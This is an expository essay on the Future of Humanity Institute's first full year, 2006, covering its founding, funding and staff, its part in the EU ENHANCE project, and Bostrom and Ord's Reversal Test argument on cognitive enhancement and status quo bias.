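# The Future of Humanity Institute in 2006: Its First Full Year and Its Work on the Ethics of Human Enhancement

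## How the institute began and what it did in 2006

The Future of Humanity Institute was a small research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. Many people know the institute for its later work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. In 2006, its first full calendar year, its main subject was human enhancement, and AI was one of many other topics. Human enhancement means using medicine or technology to raise a human capacity above its normal level, rather than to treat illness.

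### James Martin's gift

James Martin, a British-born writer and consultant on information technology, had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and grown rich from books, lectures and consulting. In June 2005 he gave the university £60 million for a school that would study the problems of the new century. He thought university researchers had become too specialised. *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* (Garner, 2005) reported that the school's first subjects would include climate change and the future of working life. According to an Oxford press officer quoted in *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005), the James Martin 21st Century School would be a largely virtual body with no central building. Bostrom's institute belonged to both the School and the Faculty of Philosophy.

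The money was modest for any single group. The university invested the endowment to yield about £3 million a year for the whole School, according to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*. The journalist Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, puts the gift higher, at more than £70 million, but describes the institute's share as enough for a few people for three years. The School, since renamed the Oxford Martin School, ended up funding the institute until 2012, according to the School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute could not count on that in 2006, and the short horizon partly explains why it sought grants so early.

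Sources disagree about when the institute began, mostly because they date different events. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki page that draws on the institute's archived reports, puts the founding in June 2005, the month of Martin's gift. The first version of the institute's website dates from October 2005, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a closing history by Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving members. The institute later counted its publications from November 2005, so that is probably the best date for the start of its work.

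### Bostrom, Savulescu and transhumanism

Bostrom was born in Sweden in 1973 and earned degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience before finishing a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. He taught at Yale for two years and came to Oxford in 2003 on a British Academy fellowship that ran until 2005. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a fellowship in 2005 and 2006 at the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, an earlier Oxford venture that Martin had financed and whose research the new School took over.

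Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to a story told at the institute, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a dinner and won him over. But Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and he can no longer recall which dinner happened when.

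Savulescu's group, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, had existed since 2003, and the new institute developed within and alongside it. For the first years the two shared offices in Littlegate House, in central Oxford. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, then at the Centre, helped to set up the institute and brainstormed names for it in a notebook. In 2006 the philosopher Guy Kahane became both deputy director of the Centre and a research associate of the institute, according to his curriculum vitae (Kahane, 2017). The two groups can be hard to separate, which matters for the question, discussed below, of who paid whom.

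Bostrom was already committed to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, for instance on memory or lifespan. He had joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Anders Sandberg, his first research colleague, also belonged to the Extropians. Sandberg had chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association from 1996 to 2000, according to a biography published by the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. So the two people who did most to shape the institute's early work on the ethics of enhancement had taken a side in that debate years earlier, though this does not count against their arguments.

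### Four programmes, then three lines of work

The first web page of the Future of Humanity Institute went up while the site was still under construction and the jobs were still unadvertised. Its stated aim was for the institute to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects." Below that came four research programmes, each with a list of questions:

- Global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm on a worldwide scale. What are the biggest threats to human survival, how probable are they, what methods can one use to study them, and are there cost-effective ways to reduce them?
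- Maximizing human potential. How could science and medicine improve thinking, mood, healthy lifespan and reproductive choice, and how can one predict whether an intervention will really make a life better?
- Ethics and public perception of human enhancement. How do different people and cultures judge possible changes in the human condition, are those judgments justified, and what biases creep in?
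- The impacts of future technologies and human transformation. What would molecular manufacturing (building things molecule by molecule) or artificial intelligence do to the human future?

The last programme also covered stranger topics, such as the simulation argument and the doomsday argument. The first is Bostrom's argument that we might be living in a computer simulation run by our descendants. The second is that our place in the sequence of all humans ever born is a reason to think the species may end sooner than we would otherwise expect.

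Two of the four programmes were about enhancement. The heading "Maximizing human potential" implies that more is better and that the task is to find the means. The programme on ethics and public perception, at least officially, left open whether enhancement was desirable, and most of the institute's well-known philosophical work of 2006 belongs to that programme.

Within a few years the institute was describing its work differently. Sandberg recalls that three main interests gradually emerged. The first, enhancement, combined the two earlier enhancement programmes with other technologies that might change the human condition. The second was still catastrophic risk, which now included existential risk, the kind that would end humanity's future or permanently ruin it. The third was method, or how to think well about such uncertain matters. This heading was new, but its questions had been scattered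 across the original page under biases, tools for studying disasters and the doomsday argument. The other two subjects depend heavily on judgment, because there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate a frequency and nobody has lived in a society of enhanced people. It therefore made sense to group these questions and study the quality of judgment as a topic of its own.

The change may have come faster than "gradually" suggests. According to Rice's *Timeline*, which cites the institute's progress report of October 2006, Bostrom had already named enhancement, catastrophic risk and better methods as three "work streams" in a welcome speech. But a website on catastrophic risks that the Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2008 still presented the subject as one of four interlinked programmes, while the Oxford Martin School's *Understanding the future of humanity* (2008), an interview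 with Bostrom from February of that year, was organised around the three. The institute had so few researchers that these were more labels for shared interests than separate departments.

In the institute's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom wrote that "we pursue an opportunistic research agenda" and gave two conditions for choosing a question. It had to be open to analysis, and new insight into it had to promise the greatest gain in humanity's ability to navigate its future. Sandberg adds that the institute's early discussions also considered whether other people, or later generations, were better placed to do the work.

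In practice, the institute's choice of research also depended on who was paying. Sandberg acknowledges that money was short in these years and that the staff sometimes took on less relevant research to cover the bills and to look respectable to the surrounding faculty. He also quotes a later explanation from inside the institute that it had too little unrestricted private money, so it had to seek academic grants, which came with their own topics.

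### Who worked there, and who paid them

Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate from Stockholm and a thesis on neural network models of memory, came for an interview in July 2005 and took up a desk at the institute in January 2006. He and Bostrom were both lodging at the time in the house of the influential moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Sandberg was the institute's first researcher, but European grant money, not Martin's, very probably supported him during 2006. The University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* page lists him in 2006 and 2007 as a researcher at the Uehiro Centre on ENHANCE, an enhancement project funded by the European Union, and dates his fellowship at the institute only from 2007. The Lifeboat biography is consistent with this, giving the Uehiro post as his job and "research associate" as his tie to the institute.

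Rebecca Roache, a philosopher, joined as a research fellow in 2006. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Roache*, her topics included how far human values depend on the sort of beings we are, and whether those values would change if we became different. Rafaela Hillerbrand, who had doctorates in philosophy and theoretical physics, arrived in December 2006 to work on decisions under risk and uncertainty. Both held the title of James Martin Research Fellow, with "in Global Risk Modelling" added in Hillerbrand's case, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Rafaela Hillerbrand*. The title suggests that the School paid them, but does not prove it. Nicholas Shackel also joined in December, as a research fellow in theoretical ethics. The Oxford Centre for Neuroethics' *Placement Record* lists Shackel as a postdoctoral fellow of the institute, so the post belonged to the institute,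 whoever funded it.

That makes four researchers, yet Sandberg writes in his history that the institute had only three salaried research staff besides the director in its early years. The three were probably Roache, Hillerbrand and Shackel, with Sandberg employed by the Uehiro Centre. However, Ough counts Sandberg among the three people Bostrom hired, and neither account names the other two, so this is uncertain. The dates do show that until December 2006 the research staff consisted only of Bostrom, Sandberg and, for part of the year, Roache.

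Toby Ord co-wrote "The Reversal Test", the institute's best-known paper of the year, with Bostrom, and later accounts tend to include him in the founding team. Ough calls him one of Bostrom's first selections but gives no date. According to the University of Oxford's page on Ord, he studied for its graduate degrees in philosophy, the BPhil and then the DPhil, from 2003 to 2009. In 2006 he was a graduate student who wrote with the director, and there is no good evidence that he was on the staff.

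Around this core stood research associates with posts elsewhere. Kahane was one, and the American economist Robin Hanson was another.

### The year's events

The institute hosted an International Methodology Workshop on 13 March 2006, before methodology had a settled place in its list of programmes. It issued progress reports in April, July and October. These were titled "Bimonthly Progress Report" but came out every three months, and the institute had dropped the word "Bimonthly" by the fourth issue, in April 2007. In July the journal *Ethics* published "The Reversal Test". In October the institute held a workshop with another young Oxford group, the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, partly "to celebrate their first few months". Rice's *Timeline*, the source for most of these dates, takes that phrase from the July report. The phrase suggests that the institute's members thought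 it had started work around the turn of the year, whatever the date of Martin's cheque.

The 2006 event with the longest-lasting effects was probably the launch of Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people go wrong in their reasoning and what they might do about it. Its first post appeared on 20 November. An early version of the site listed 21 contributors, six of whom had ties to the institute: Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache, Shackel, Kahane and Hanson. Most of the others were outsiders, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who had known Bostrom through the Extropians. Rice credits Hanson with starting the blog, while Sandberg treats it as part of the institute's outreach. These accounts can both be true, since it was a group blog with institutional backing. It later became Hanson's personal blog, and it also led to LessWrong, a much larger forum on rationality that opened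 in 2009.

### Counting the output

For the period from November 2005 to July 2007, the institute reported 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books, plus 20 reprints and translations and another 32 papers in preparation. Sandberg calls this very prolific. The total seems almost too high for a group of this size, even over some twenty months, and two of the researchers were present for only the last eight. It probably includes work by research associates, or work that people had begun before they joined. The institute counted publications broadly. Its later list of books included a volume of essays on Wittgenstein that Kahane had co-edited, which has little to do with the future of humanity.

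A count also gives every item the same weight, so it is a poor measure of how much new thinking the institute produced. The seven journal papers Bostrom lists for 2006 include the 25-page article in *Ethics*, a seven-page piece on the idea of a world with a single top-level decision-maker, and a short history of transhumanist thought, versions of which had already appeared twice in 2005. His other publications that year include a magazine article for *New Scientist* and a two-page contribution to the World Economic Forum's annual.

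The number of papers also doesn't show how much attention the institute received. In the Google Scholar results tallied on Rice's page in December 2021, only 16 items from 2006 mentioned the institute by name, compared with 496 from 2020. Some of the papers were written because a grant required them. The largest of these grants, the European one for ENHANCE, also set the institute's main subject for its first years. Sandberg concedes that the spread of topics caused "some concern about lack of clear focus".

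## The ethics of human enhancement and the ENHANCE project

Bioethicists had been arguing for years about whether doctors and engineers should improve healthy people as well as treat sick ones. The question assumes that one can distinguish enhancement from treatment.

### Therapy and enhancement

Therapy aims to bring a sick or injured person back towards normal functioning, while human enhancement raises a capacity above its normal level. Insulin for a diabetic is clearly therapy, and steroids for a healthy sprinter are clearly enhancement. But "normal" could mean normal for the species, for an age group or for one particular person. A drug that gave a woman of eighty the memory she had at thirty would restore what she had lost, but it would also put her far above the norm for her age.

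Vaccination is harder to classify. It gives healthy people a resistance that unvaccinated people mostly lack, which looks like enhancement, but most people count it as ordinary medicine because it aims to prevent disease. The European Commission's ethics advisers seem to have reasoned similarly about electronic implants, according to *Human Enhancement* (2009), a study for the European Parliament by Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues. The advisers would have allowed enhancing implants only to bring people into the normal range or to improve their health prospects, and they gave an immune system resistant to HIV as an example of the second. Very few people naturally have such an immune system, so a strict rule against going beyond the normal would have forbidden it.

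A healthy student who takes a dementia drug before an exam takes the same pill as a patient. The line between treatment and enhancement therefore has to be drawn between uses rather than technologies, and uses are much harder to police once a drug is on the market. Coenen and colleagues expected research on age-related brain disease to produce, as a side effect, drugs that improve the performance of young and healthy people. They also noted that the existing evidence of benefit in healthy people came mainly from those who were short of sleep or under stress, a condition they thought closer to disease than to well-being. Even the student may therefore be a less clear case of enhancement than she first appears.

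Education raises people's reasoning far above what an untrained mind can manage, and nobody calls it treatment. Whether it is enhancement depends on the definition. Coenen and colleagues count only interventions "in the human body", which excludes schooling. The Oxford researchers defined cognitive enhancement, the improvement of mental capacities such as memory or attention, broadly enough to include it. If schooling counts, hardly anyone opposes enhancement as such, and critics have to say what is wrong with particular means of achieving it. They might answer that a pupil learns through effort and understanding, whereas a pill works regardless. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns effort rather than whether the result exceeds some normal level.

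Coenen and colleagues replaced the two-way split between therapy and enhancement with three groups: interventions that restore or prevent without enhancing, therapeutic enhancements, and non-therapeutic enhancements. An example of a therapeutic enhancement is giving a person born without arms artificial ones that outperform natural arms. Several of the experts they consulted still wanted to keep the old distinction, though it is vague, because health services must decide what to pay for first. That seems the best use for the distinction, which is a poor guide to what is morally wrong.

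### The two sides in 2006

Advocates of human enhancement called their opponents bioconservatives. These thinkers held that enhancement, or its stronger forms, should be resisted, but they otherwise had little in common.

Leon Kass, a physician who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics until 2005, thought that the wish to master our own nature puts human dignity at risk, and that limits such as mortality help to make a life serious. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a nature all humans share, so biotechnology that changes this nature could undermine those rights. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that a child whose parents chose her genes might find it harder to regard her life as her own, because she cannot contest their choice the way she could argue with her upbringing and reject it. Michael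 Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, argued in "The Case against Perfection" (2004) that parents should stay "open to the unbidden", and that those who design their children lose the ability to accept them as they come.

On the other side, Savulescu had argued in 2001 that parents have a moral obligation to select, from the children they could have, the one with the best prospects in life, even if society as a whole gains nothing. Bostrom had defended enhancement in print since at least 2003. In a 2005 article on "posthuman dignity", he answered the line of thought in Kass and Fukuyama by arguing that enhanced beings could have dignity too, and that granting it to them need not take any away from the unenhanced. Others found the opposition to enhancement puzzling, given how warmly people welcome education. Bostrom and Toby Ord suspected that the opposition came partly from status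 quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

A common reply to Habermas is that no child chooses her genes anyway, and that leaving them to chance is no better for her than letting a parent choose. This only partly answers Habermas, because he objected to one person's power over another, which is absent when genes are left to chance.

The two sides often disagreed about what kind of question they were answering. Much of the Oxford work dealt with consequentialist reasons, which concern only how good or bad the results of an act or policy are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) ask only whether the long-term results of better cognition would be good on balance, and they allow that other moral constraints may exist. They also remark that it can be hard to tell whether Kass objects to the effects of an intervention or to the exercise of control itself. Evidence of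 benefits could in principle change his mind only if he objects to the effects.

### Does intelligence help if everyone has more of it?

One objection did concern results, and it would make most of the promised benefits disappear. A positional good is one whose value depends on having more of it than other people, like a place near the front of a queue. The bioethicist Søren Holm argued in a 1994 essay that intelligence is largely a good of this sort, and Kean Birch made a similar case in the journal *Bioethics* in 2005. Holm's version, as Bostrom and Ord quote it, comes to roughly this:

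1. What a person gains from being more intelligent is mainly higher social status.
2. Status is relative, so if everyone improves, nobody moves up.
3. Intelligence has no general connection with happiness or with getting what one wants.
4. There is little evidence that greater intelligence would improve the world through wiser decisions and useful inventions.

It follows that a general rise in intelligence would probably benefit no one. The argument needs the last two premises because without them intelligence could be useful in ways unrelated to status.

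Birch considered raising everyone's intelligence either to the same level or by the same amount, and concluded that "in either case no one actually benefits over anyone else." This is a strange standard, because a benefit normally leaves a person better off than she would otherwise have been, whether or not she overtakes anyone. The conclusion is also wrong by Birch's own standard if everyone ends up at the same level, since those who would have been at the bottom catch up with those at the top.

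The main problem is the first premise. If a cleverer researcher finds a cure, the patient recovers regardless of how either of them ranks. Similarly, literacy gives nobody an edge in a country where everyone can read, yet few people would want to give it up. Holm asks what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could attend them. They would presumably have less, but their students would still learn.

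These replies also weaken the third premise. Even if inventors are no happier than other people, everyone else can still use what they invent.

The fourth premise is harder to dismiss, because it is a claim about evidence. Bostrom and Ord answer it with a thought experiment about a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, who debate whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen science, let alone literature, music or humour. The example shows that intelligence can produce great goods that do not depend on rank. However, the gap between Australopithecus and modern humans is enormous, so the example is little evidence of what a modest improvement would do. Benefits of this kind are plausible, but Holm could fairly ask for better evidence of their size.

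Effects that do not depend on rank can also be bad. Bostrom and Ord list better weapons among their opponents' fears. So defeating the argument from positional goods shows only that one has to look at all the effects of enhancement, not that enhancement would be good overall.

The argument also has some force when the number of prizes is fixed. If a university has a hundred places, each applicant has a reason to take a drug that improves exam results, but if they all take it, the same hundred may get in and everyone has the side effects. Some experts consulted by Coenen and colleagues also worried that society could gradually come to require enhancement. These are good reasons for caution about drugs in competitive settings, but greater intelligence could still be valuable if everyone had it.

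### The European project

ENHANCE's full title was "Enhancing Human Capacities: Ethics, Regulation and European Policy". The European Union funded the project through the Sixth Framework Programme, its main research fund at the time. Ruud ter Meulen, a professor of medical ethics at Bristol, coordinated it. Sandberg dates ENHANCE to 2006–2008 and calls it the institute's first major project.

The project covered cognition, mood, physical performance in sport, and life extension. CORDIS, the Commission's database of funded research, lists four objectives:

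- to document current and imminent scientific advances in these areas
- to evaluate them from a philosophical, ethical and social perspective
- to help policy-makers deal with them
- to promote public understanding of the technologies and the debate

The ENHANCE project description calls human enhancement technologies "dual-use", meaning that a technology developed to heal people can also improve healthy ones. The term usually refers to technologies with both civilian and military uses. The plan was to combine literature searches, workshops and a conference.

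Oxford handled the project's work on cognition, with the institute and the Uehiro Centre working as one team. The project's website opened in March 2006, according to Miah's *Enhance Project* (2006). In *Enhancement Project Website* (2006), posted at the end of that month under the name Anders3, Sandberg described cognitive enhancement as "my part". In *EU Enhance Project* (2006), a sympathetic North American blogger was amazed that the EU was so far ahead, since Europeans had until then shown "considerable distaste" for anything involving human genetics.

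The EU had not taken a side, though the surprise was understandable. Coenen and colleagues note that the team held a fairly broad range of views and that its partners included leading transhumanists. Ter Meulen's position was moderate. He thought enhancement might contribute a lot to human life, but that policy and shared values such as justice, solidarity and dignity should guide its introduction.

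The critics also took part in a four-day workshop for the project in Stockholm, which the Stockholm Bioethics Centre and the Uehiro Centre organised. The Stockholm centre's public announcement, *Enhancing Human Capacities*, lists Holm as a speaker alongside Bostrom and Savulescu. The questions included whether there is a non-arbitrary line between therapy and enhancement, and whether society must correct the injustices of the "genetic lottery", possibly even in professional sport.

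### What the Oxford group said about cognition

Sandberg and Bostrom's "Converging Cognitive Enhancements" (2006), published in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences* in December, was the group's main survey of the subject that year. It defines cognitive enhancement as "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind". The definition doesn't mention illness or medicine, so it does not depend on the disputed line between therapy and enhancement. The article reviews the methods then available and discusses how they might soon converge.

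Convergence was a fashionable word, which a 2002 report for the US National Science Foundation had used for the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Sandberg and Bostrom considered cognitive enhancement a prime example, because it merges disciplines and raises problems that go beyond the debates of any single field. For instance, an expert in medical ethics can assess a memory drug but may have little to say about software that does a similar job.

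In 2009 Bostrom and Sandberg published *Cognitive Enhancement*, a longer treatment of methods, ethics and regulation, including questions about authenticity, the good life and the role of medicine. They concede that nearly all the unconventional methods, such as gene therapy and neural implants, were still experimental, but give several reasons to take them seriously. One is that a cheap pill that safely improved thinking would compare very well with years of extra education. Another is that unconventional methods face regulatory problems that may hold back progress. Regulators normally approve a drug as a treatment for a particular condition, so a company has no obvious way to bring to market a drug that only helps healthy people.

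Bostrom had reservations about some enhancements. Smith (2006), in *The modern make-over*, interviewed him for *Nature*'s news service around the time of TransVision, an enhancement conference held in Helsinki that August. Bostrom said that modafinil and caffeine can temporarily reduce the need for sleep, but he advised caution about reducing it permanently. He asked why, if sleeping less were such a good thing, humans had not already evolved to need less sleep. He and Sandberg later developed this question into a general method for judging proposed enhancements.

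In 2009 Coenen and colleagues still found little evidence that any drug improved cognition in healthy people, especially compared with traditional ways of keeping the mind sharp. Some of the recorded improvements were small and very short-lived. Many experts expected better and safer drugs, and Coenen and colleagues thought that allowing companies to develop drugs for healthy people would bring them sooner, which supports the complaint about regulation. The philosophical arguments don't depend on this evidence, because Bostrom and Ord assume a safe and affordable method. But the weak evidence makes the subject less urgent, and urgency was supposed to be one of the institute's reasons for choosing what to study.

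The essay collection *Enhancing Human Capacities* (Savulescu, ter Meulen and Kahane, 2011) brought together the project's results on science, ethics and policy. Most of its chapters came out of ENHANCE, according to its listing at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln.

### Conviction or grant money?

According to Sandberg's history, the group set out in ENHANCE to produce the "deliverables" promised to the funder while creating "a protected space" for the core questions that really interested its members. The staff also took on less relevant work to cover the bills, so one could conclude that the enhancement work was mostly a way to fund the institute.

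The institute's interest in enhancement did not come only from the ENHANCE project. Savulescu and Bostrom had both published on the subject before the institute existed, and the institute's first web page listed four programmes, two of them on enhancement. Four days before his post about the ENHANCE website, Sandberg mentioned on his blog an article on the economic case against ageing, a topic outside his share of the project. "The Reversal Test" acknowledges many colleagues and audiences in its opening note, but no funder. Sandberg calls enhancement "a natural fit" for a group interested in any technology that could change the human condition.

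The institute probably worked on enhancement out of conviction, but the grant increased the amount of that work and shaped its form. A funder who wanted reports on cognition would get surveys of methods and reviews of policy that the staff might not have written otherwise. Hiring had a similar effect, since outside members of the faculty sat on the appointment panels and some recruits had to produce work that ordinary academics could follow. With unrestricted money, the institute would probably have done less on enhancement and started work on catastrophic risk sooner. However, Sandberg was writing in 2024, when the institute was famous for other things, and hindsight may have made the early work look more like a detour than it felt at the time.

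The enhancement work began to wind down around 2010. Sandberg gives two reasons: its likely impact over the coming years had come to seem minor compared with that of catastrophic risks and AI, and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions without reaching a consensus. He presents this as the institute's normal practice of starting work on a neglected topic, showing that progress is possible, and then leaving it to others.

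The end of European funding in 2008 probably mattered too, although he does not mention it as a cause. Some members continued to work on enhancement. Sandberg and colleagues at the Uehiro Centre later studied whether drugs could strengthen or weaken romantic attachment, and in 2014 Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence.

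## The Reversal Test and its critics

"The Reversal Test" addresses only whether the long-term results of safe cognitive enhancement would be good on balance, leaving other moral constraints aside. Nobody can answer even this narrow question with much rigour, because it requires predicting the social and political effects and then judging whether they are good, and both steps are extremely uncertain. Bostrom and Ord note that people face the same difficulty when deciding whether to marry or to back a major social reform. Such decisions must rest partly on intuition, so removing a strong bias may sometimes help more than gathering further facts.

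### Evidence of status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord were worried about status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a study in which Raymond Hartman and two colleagues (1991) surveyed electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered each customer six combinations of reliability and price, including the service the customer already had.

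Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

It seems unlikely that the two groups happened to have opposite tastes. But households don't get their electricity supply at random, and people who are used to power cuts may have bought a generator. Bostrom and Ord admit that any single study is easy to explain away, and they rely on a much larger body of work, in which further experiments ruled out many rival explanations.

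None of the studies Bostrom and Ord describe is about enhancement, so the evidence that status quo bias affects bioethics is indirect. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* adds a historical parallel. Coffee, now an ordinary aid to concentration, was at first unacceptable to many people and illegal in some countries. The parallel suggests bias but doesn't establish it, because people have also resisted new things that were harmful. Bostrom and Ord therefore needed a way to check a particular judgment for bias.

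### The test and its premises

The Reversal Test is the rule that whoever thinks both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad must explain why its present value is best. For intelligence, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A critic believes that raising people's intelligence a little would make things worse overall.
2. The critic also believes that lowering it a little would make things worse.
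3. These beliefs together imply that the present level is a local optimum, a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.
4. A continuous quantity has a wide range of possible values, and very few of them are local optima.
5. So it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them, unless something explains why it is.
6. If the critic can offer no explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

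An invented example shows how much the fourth premise depends on the size of the change. Suppose intelligence can take any value on a 100-point scale with three local optima. A step of 1 point can make things worse in both directions only if it starts less than 1 point from an optimum, which limits the starting positions to a 2-point stretch around each optimum. Two positions exactly one step apart can't both qualify, since each would have to be better than the other, so at most half of each stretch counts. Such positions therefore make up at most 3% of the scale. For a step of 10 points, the same reasoning gives a limit of 30%.

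A critic who opposes both a small rise and a small fall is claiming that the current level is better than those just above and below it, which is rarely the case. Someone who opposes only large changes may not be making that claim. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. This matters because transhumanists often hope for such changes.

The example also assumes that the present position is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. If some process had already moved intelligence towards a good value, we could infer little from the rarity of local optima.

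Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, doubts that we can place intelligence on a continuous scale. Bostrom and Ord partly anticipated this. They don't assume that intelligence is a single thing, and they say their argument can use a specific ability instead, such as memory or verbal fluency. Birch also objects that raising and lowering intelligence could be bad for different reasons, since enhancement might threaten equality while degradation threatens justice. That is true, and it is probably how most local optima arise. But if more intelligence has one drawback and less has another, the two must balance at some level, and Birch gives no reason to think that we are at that level now.

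The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that a human being is not a collection of parameters that one can optimise separately. Bostrom and Ord could reply that they ask about the overall consequences of a change, including its effects on the rest of the person. But if our abilities and institutions have adapted to one another over a long time, changing one of them alone is more likely to do harm, and the present level is less of a coincidence than the fourth premise suggests. This argument is weaker if the other abilities and institutions could adjust quickly.

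### Four ways to meet the challenge

Bostrom and Ord do not think preferring the status quo is always a mistake. They consider four explanations a critic might give for preferring it, but they think none of them works for intelligence.

**Evolutionary adaptation.** Natural selection has probably set the size of the human heart at about the right level for the body, because people with badly proportioned hearts would have left fewer descendants. A critic could say the same about intelligence. Bostrom and Ord have four replies:

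- The environment has changed. Numeracy, literacy and long concentration on abstract material matter far more now than they did on the savanna.
- Some old trade-offs have eased. A larger brain needs more energy and makes birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in much of the world and surgeons can perform caesareans.
- Evolution works by trial and error, and may never have hit upon an improvement that needed several mutations at once.
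- Evolution favours whatever spreads genes, which is often different from what makes lives go well. Cruelty and cheating may have helped some of our ancestors to reproduce.

The fourth reply seems the most important, because it would still hold if the environment had never changed. Kahane and Savulescu (2015) generalise it in *Normal Human Variation*. They argue that because "blind" influences set the natural level of our capacities, that level is unlikely to be optimal by our own values, whatever they are. They infer that there is some reason either to raise or to lower it. This inference doesn't establish which, but for intelligence, the nearly universal belief that lowering it would be bad favours raising it.

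In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen applies the evolutionary argument to the bias itself, suggesting that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. They may well have, but, as before, a habit of mind can help people survive without being a good guide to which changes would improve the world.

A critic can admit that the present level of intelligence is not the best one and still argue that the transition costs of raising it would be too high. Similarly, the United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch, because switching would be so expensive. With enhancement, schools might have to rewrite their curricula, and ordinary parents might struggle with much cleverer children. Bostrom and Ord reply that the transition costs would come once while the benefits would be permanent. They add that schools already rewrite curricula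 for trivial reasons and that many bright children already have less bright parents. But they admit that nobody could weigh every cost against every gain, and that status quo bias could affect the weighing.

One objection concerns risk: leaving things alone may be prudent if the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty by itself favours neither side, because results can also turn out better than anyone expected. The two sides should be compared by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. To take invented numbers, a 90% chance of gaining 5 units justifies a 10% chance of losing 40, but not a 10% chance of losing 50. A critic therefore has to argue that the expected losses are larger than the expected gains.

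Bostrom and Ord use a tribe of Australopithecus, which could not have foreseen literature or science, to argue that the unforeseen gains may be enormous. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) is less sure that the tribe would have gained overall. Modern intelligence brought longer lives, but people in pre-industrial groups seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial societies. Bostrom and Ord could answer that art and understanding have value beyond the happiness they bring, though a critic need not agree. Clarke also points out that cleverer people might remain selfish and parochial. This explains why the present level might be a local optimum better than most critics do, because it identifies something that would get worse as intelligence rose. A critic would still have to show that the extra harm would exceed the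 extra good, including any help that intelligence gives in reducing threats to humanity.

On person-affecting moral views, we should benefit people who exist or will exist whatever we decide, but we have no general reason to create better-off people instead of others. Even if enhanced people would have wonderful lives, that would be no reason to create them. Bostrom and Ord reply that people who hold such views would still think it wrong to select embryos for severe cognitive disability. They argue that if this is wrong because it would burden people already alive, then a more capable younger generation could also benefit those people, for instance by finding new cures.

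The case is simpler for people who already exist. Nearly everyone agrees that eating lead paint to lower one's own intelligence would be foolish, so people who would also refuse a small increase have to explain why their present level is ideal. A very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original one. Bostrom and Ord compare this to growing up, which also changes people profoundly, though nobody regards it as a misfortune for the child. The comparison helps but isn't decisive, since children are supposed to grow up and adults already have settled projects and relationships.

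### The poisoned water supply

The Double Reversal Test extends the Reversal Test to cases where these four explanations are hard to weigh. In Bostrom and Ord's introductory example, a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence exactly enough to cancel the damage. It seems clear that people should use the therapy.

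Many years later the chemical is about to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident as their brains recover. Almost everyone would say that they should not add poison to the water to keep their intelligence where it is. Yet doing nothing has the same result as giving the therapy to a population that was never poisoned, so if the result is good in one case, it should be good in the other.

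The story works by separating two meanings of "the status quo": the present value of a quantity and what will happen if nobody intervenes. In ordinary debates about enhancement, both are reasons to do nothing. But when the poison is about to disappear, keeping the present level of intelligence requires action, and most people find they don't care enough about that level to act.

Critics can answer the simple test by appealing to transition costs or risk, but in the extended test they have already had to take these into account. The recovering population will also need new curricula and face unknown dangers, so anyone who would let the recovery happen has implicitly judged that the gains outweigh these costs and risks. The extended test therefore gives what Bostrom and Ord call a strong prima facie case for enhancement, whereas the simple test gives only a reason to suspect bias.

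A possible weakness is that poisoning a water supply is repugnant in itself, which might explain the answer. Replacing the poison with a free and harmless pill that keeps intelligence at its old level removes this difficulty. Most people would probably still refuse the pill, but a critic could consistently accept it, and the test provides no further argument against that view. The argument works only on people who share the intuition about the recovery.

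The change might also be more disruptive for a population that had never needed the therapy than for the people in the story, who recover gradually and have long been used to it. Bostrom and Ord consider this difference in familiarity and think its effect would be far too small to decide the matter. If the problem is the speed of the change, that is a reason to introduce enhancement slowly rather than reject it.

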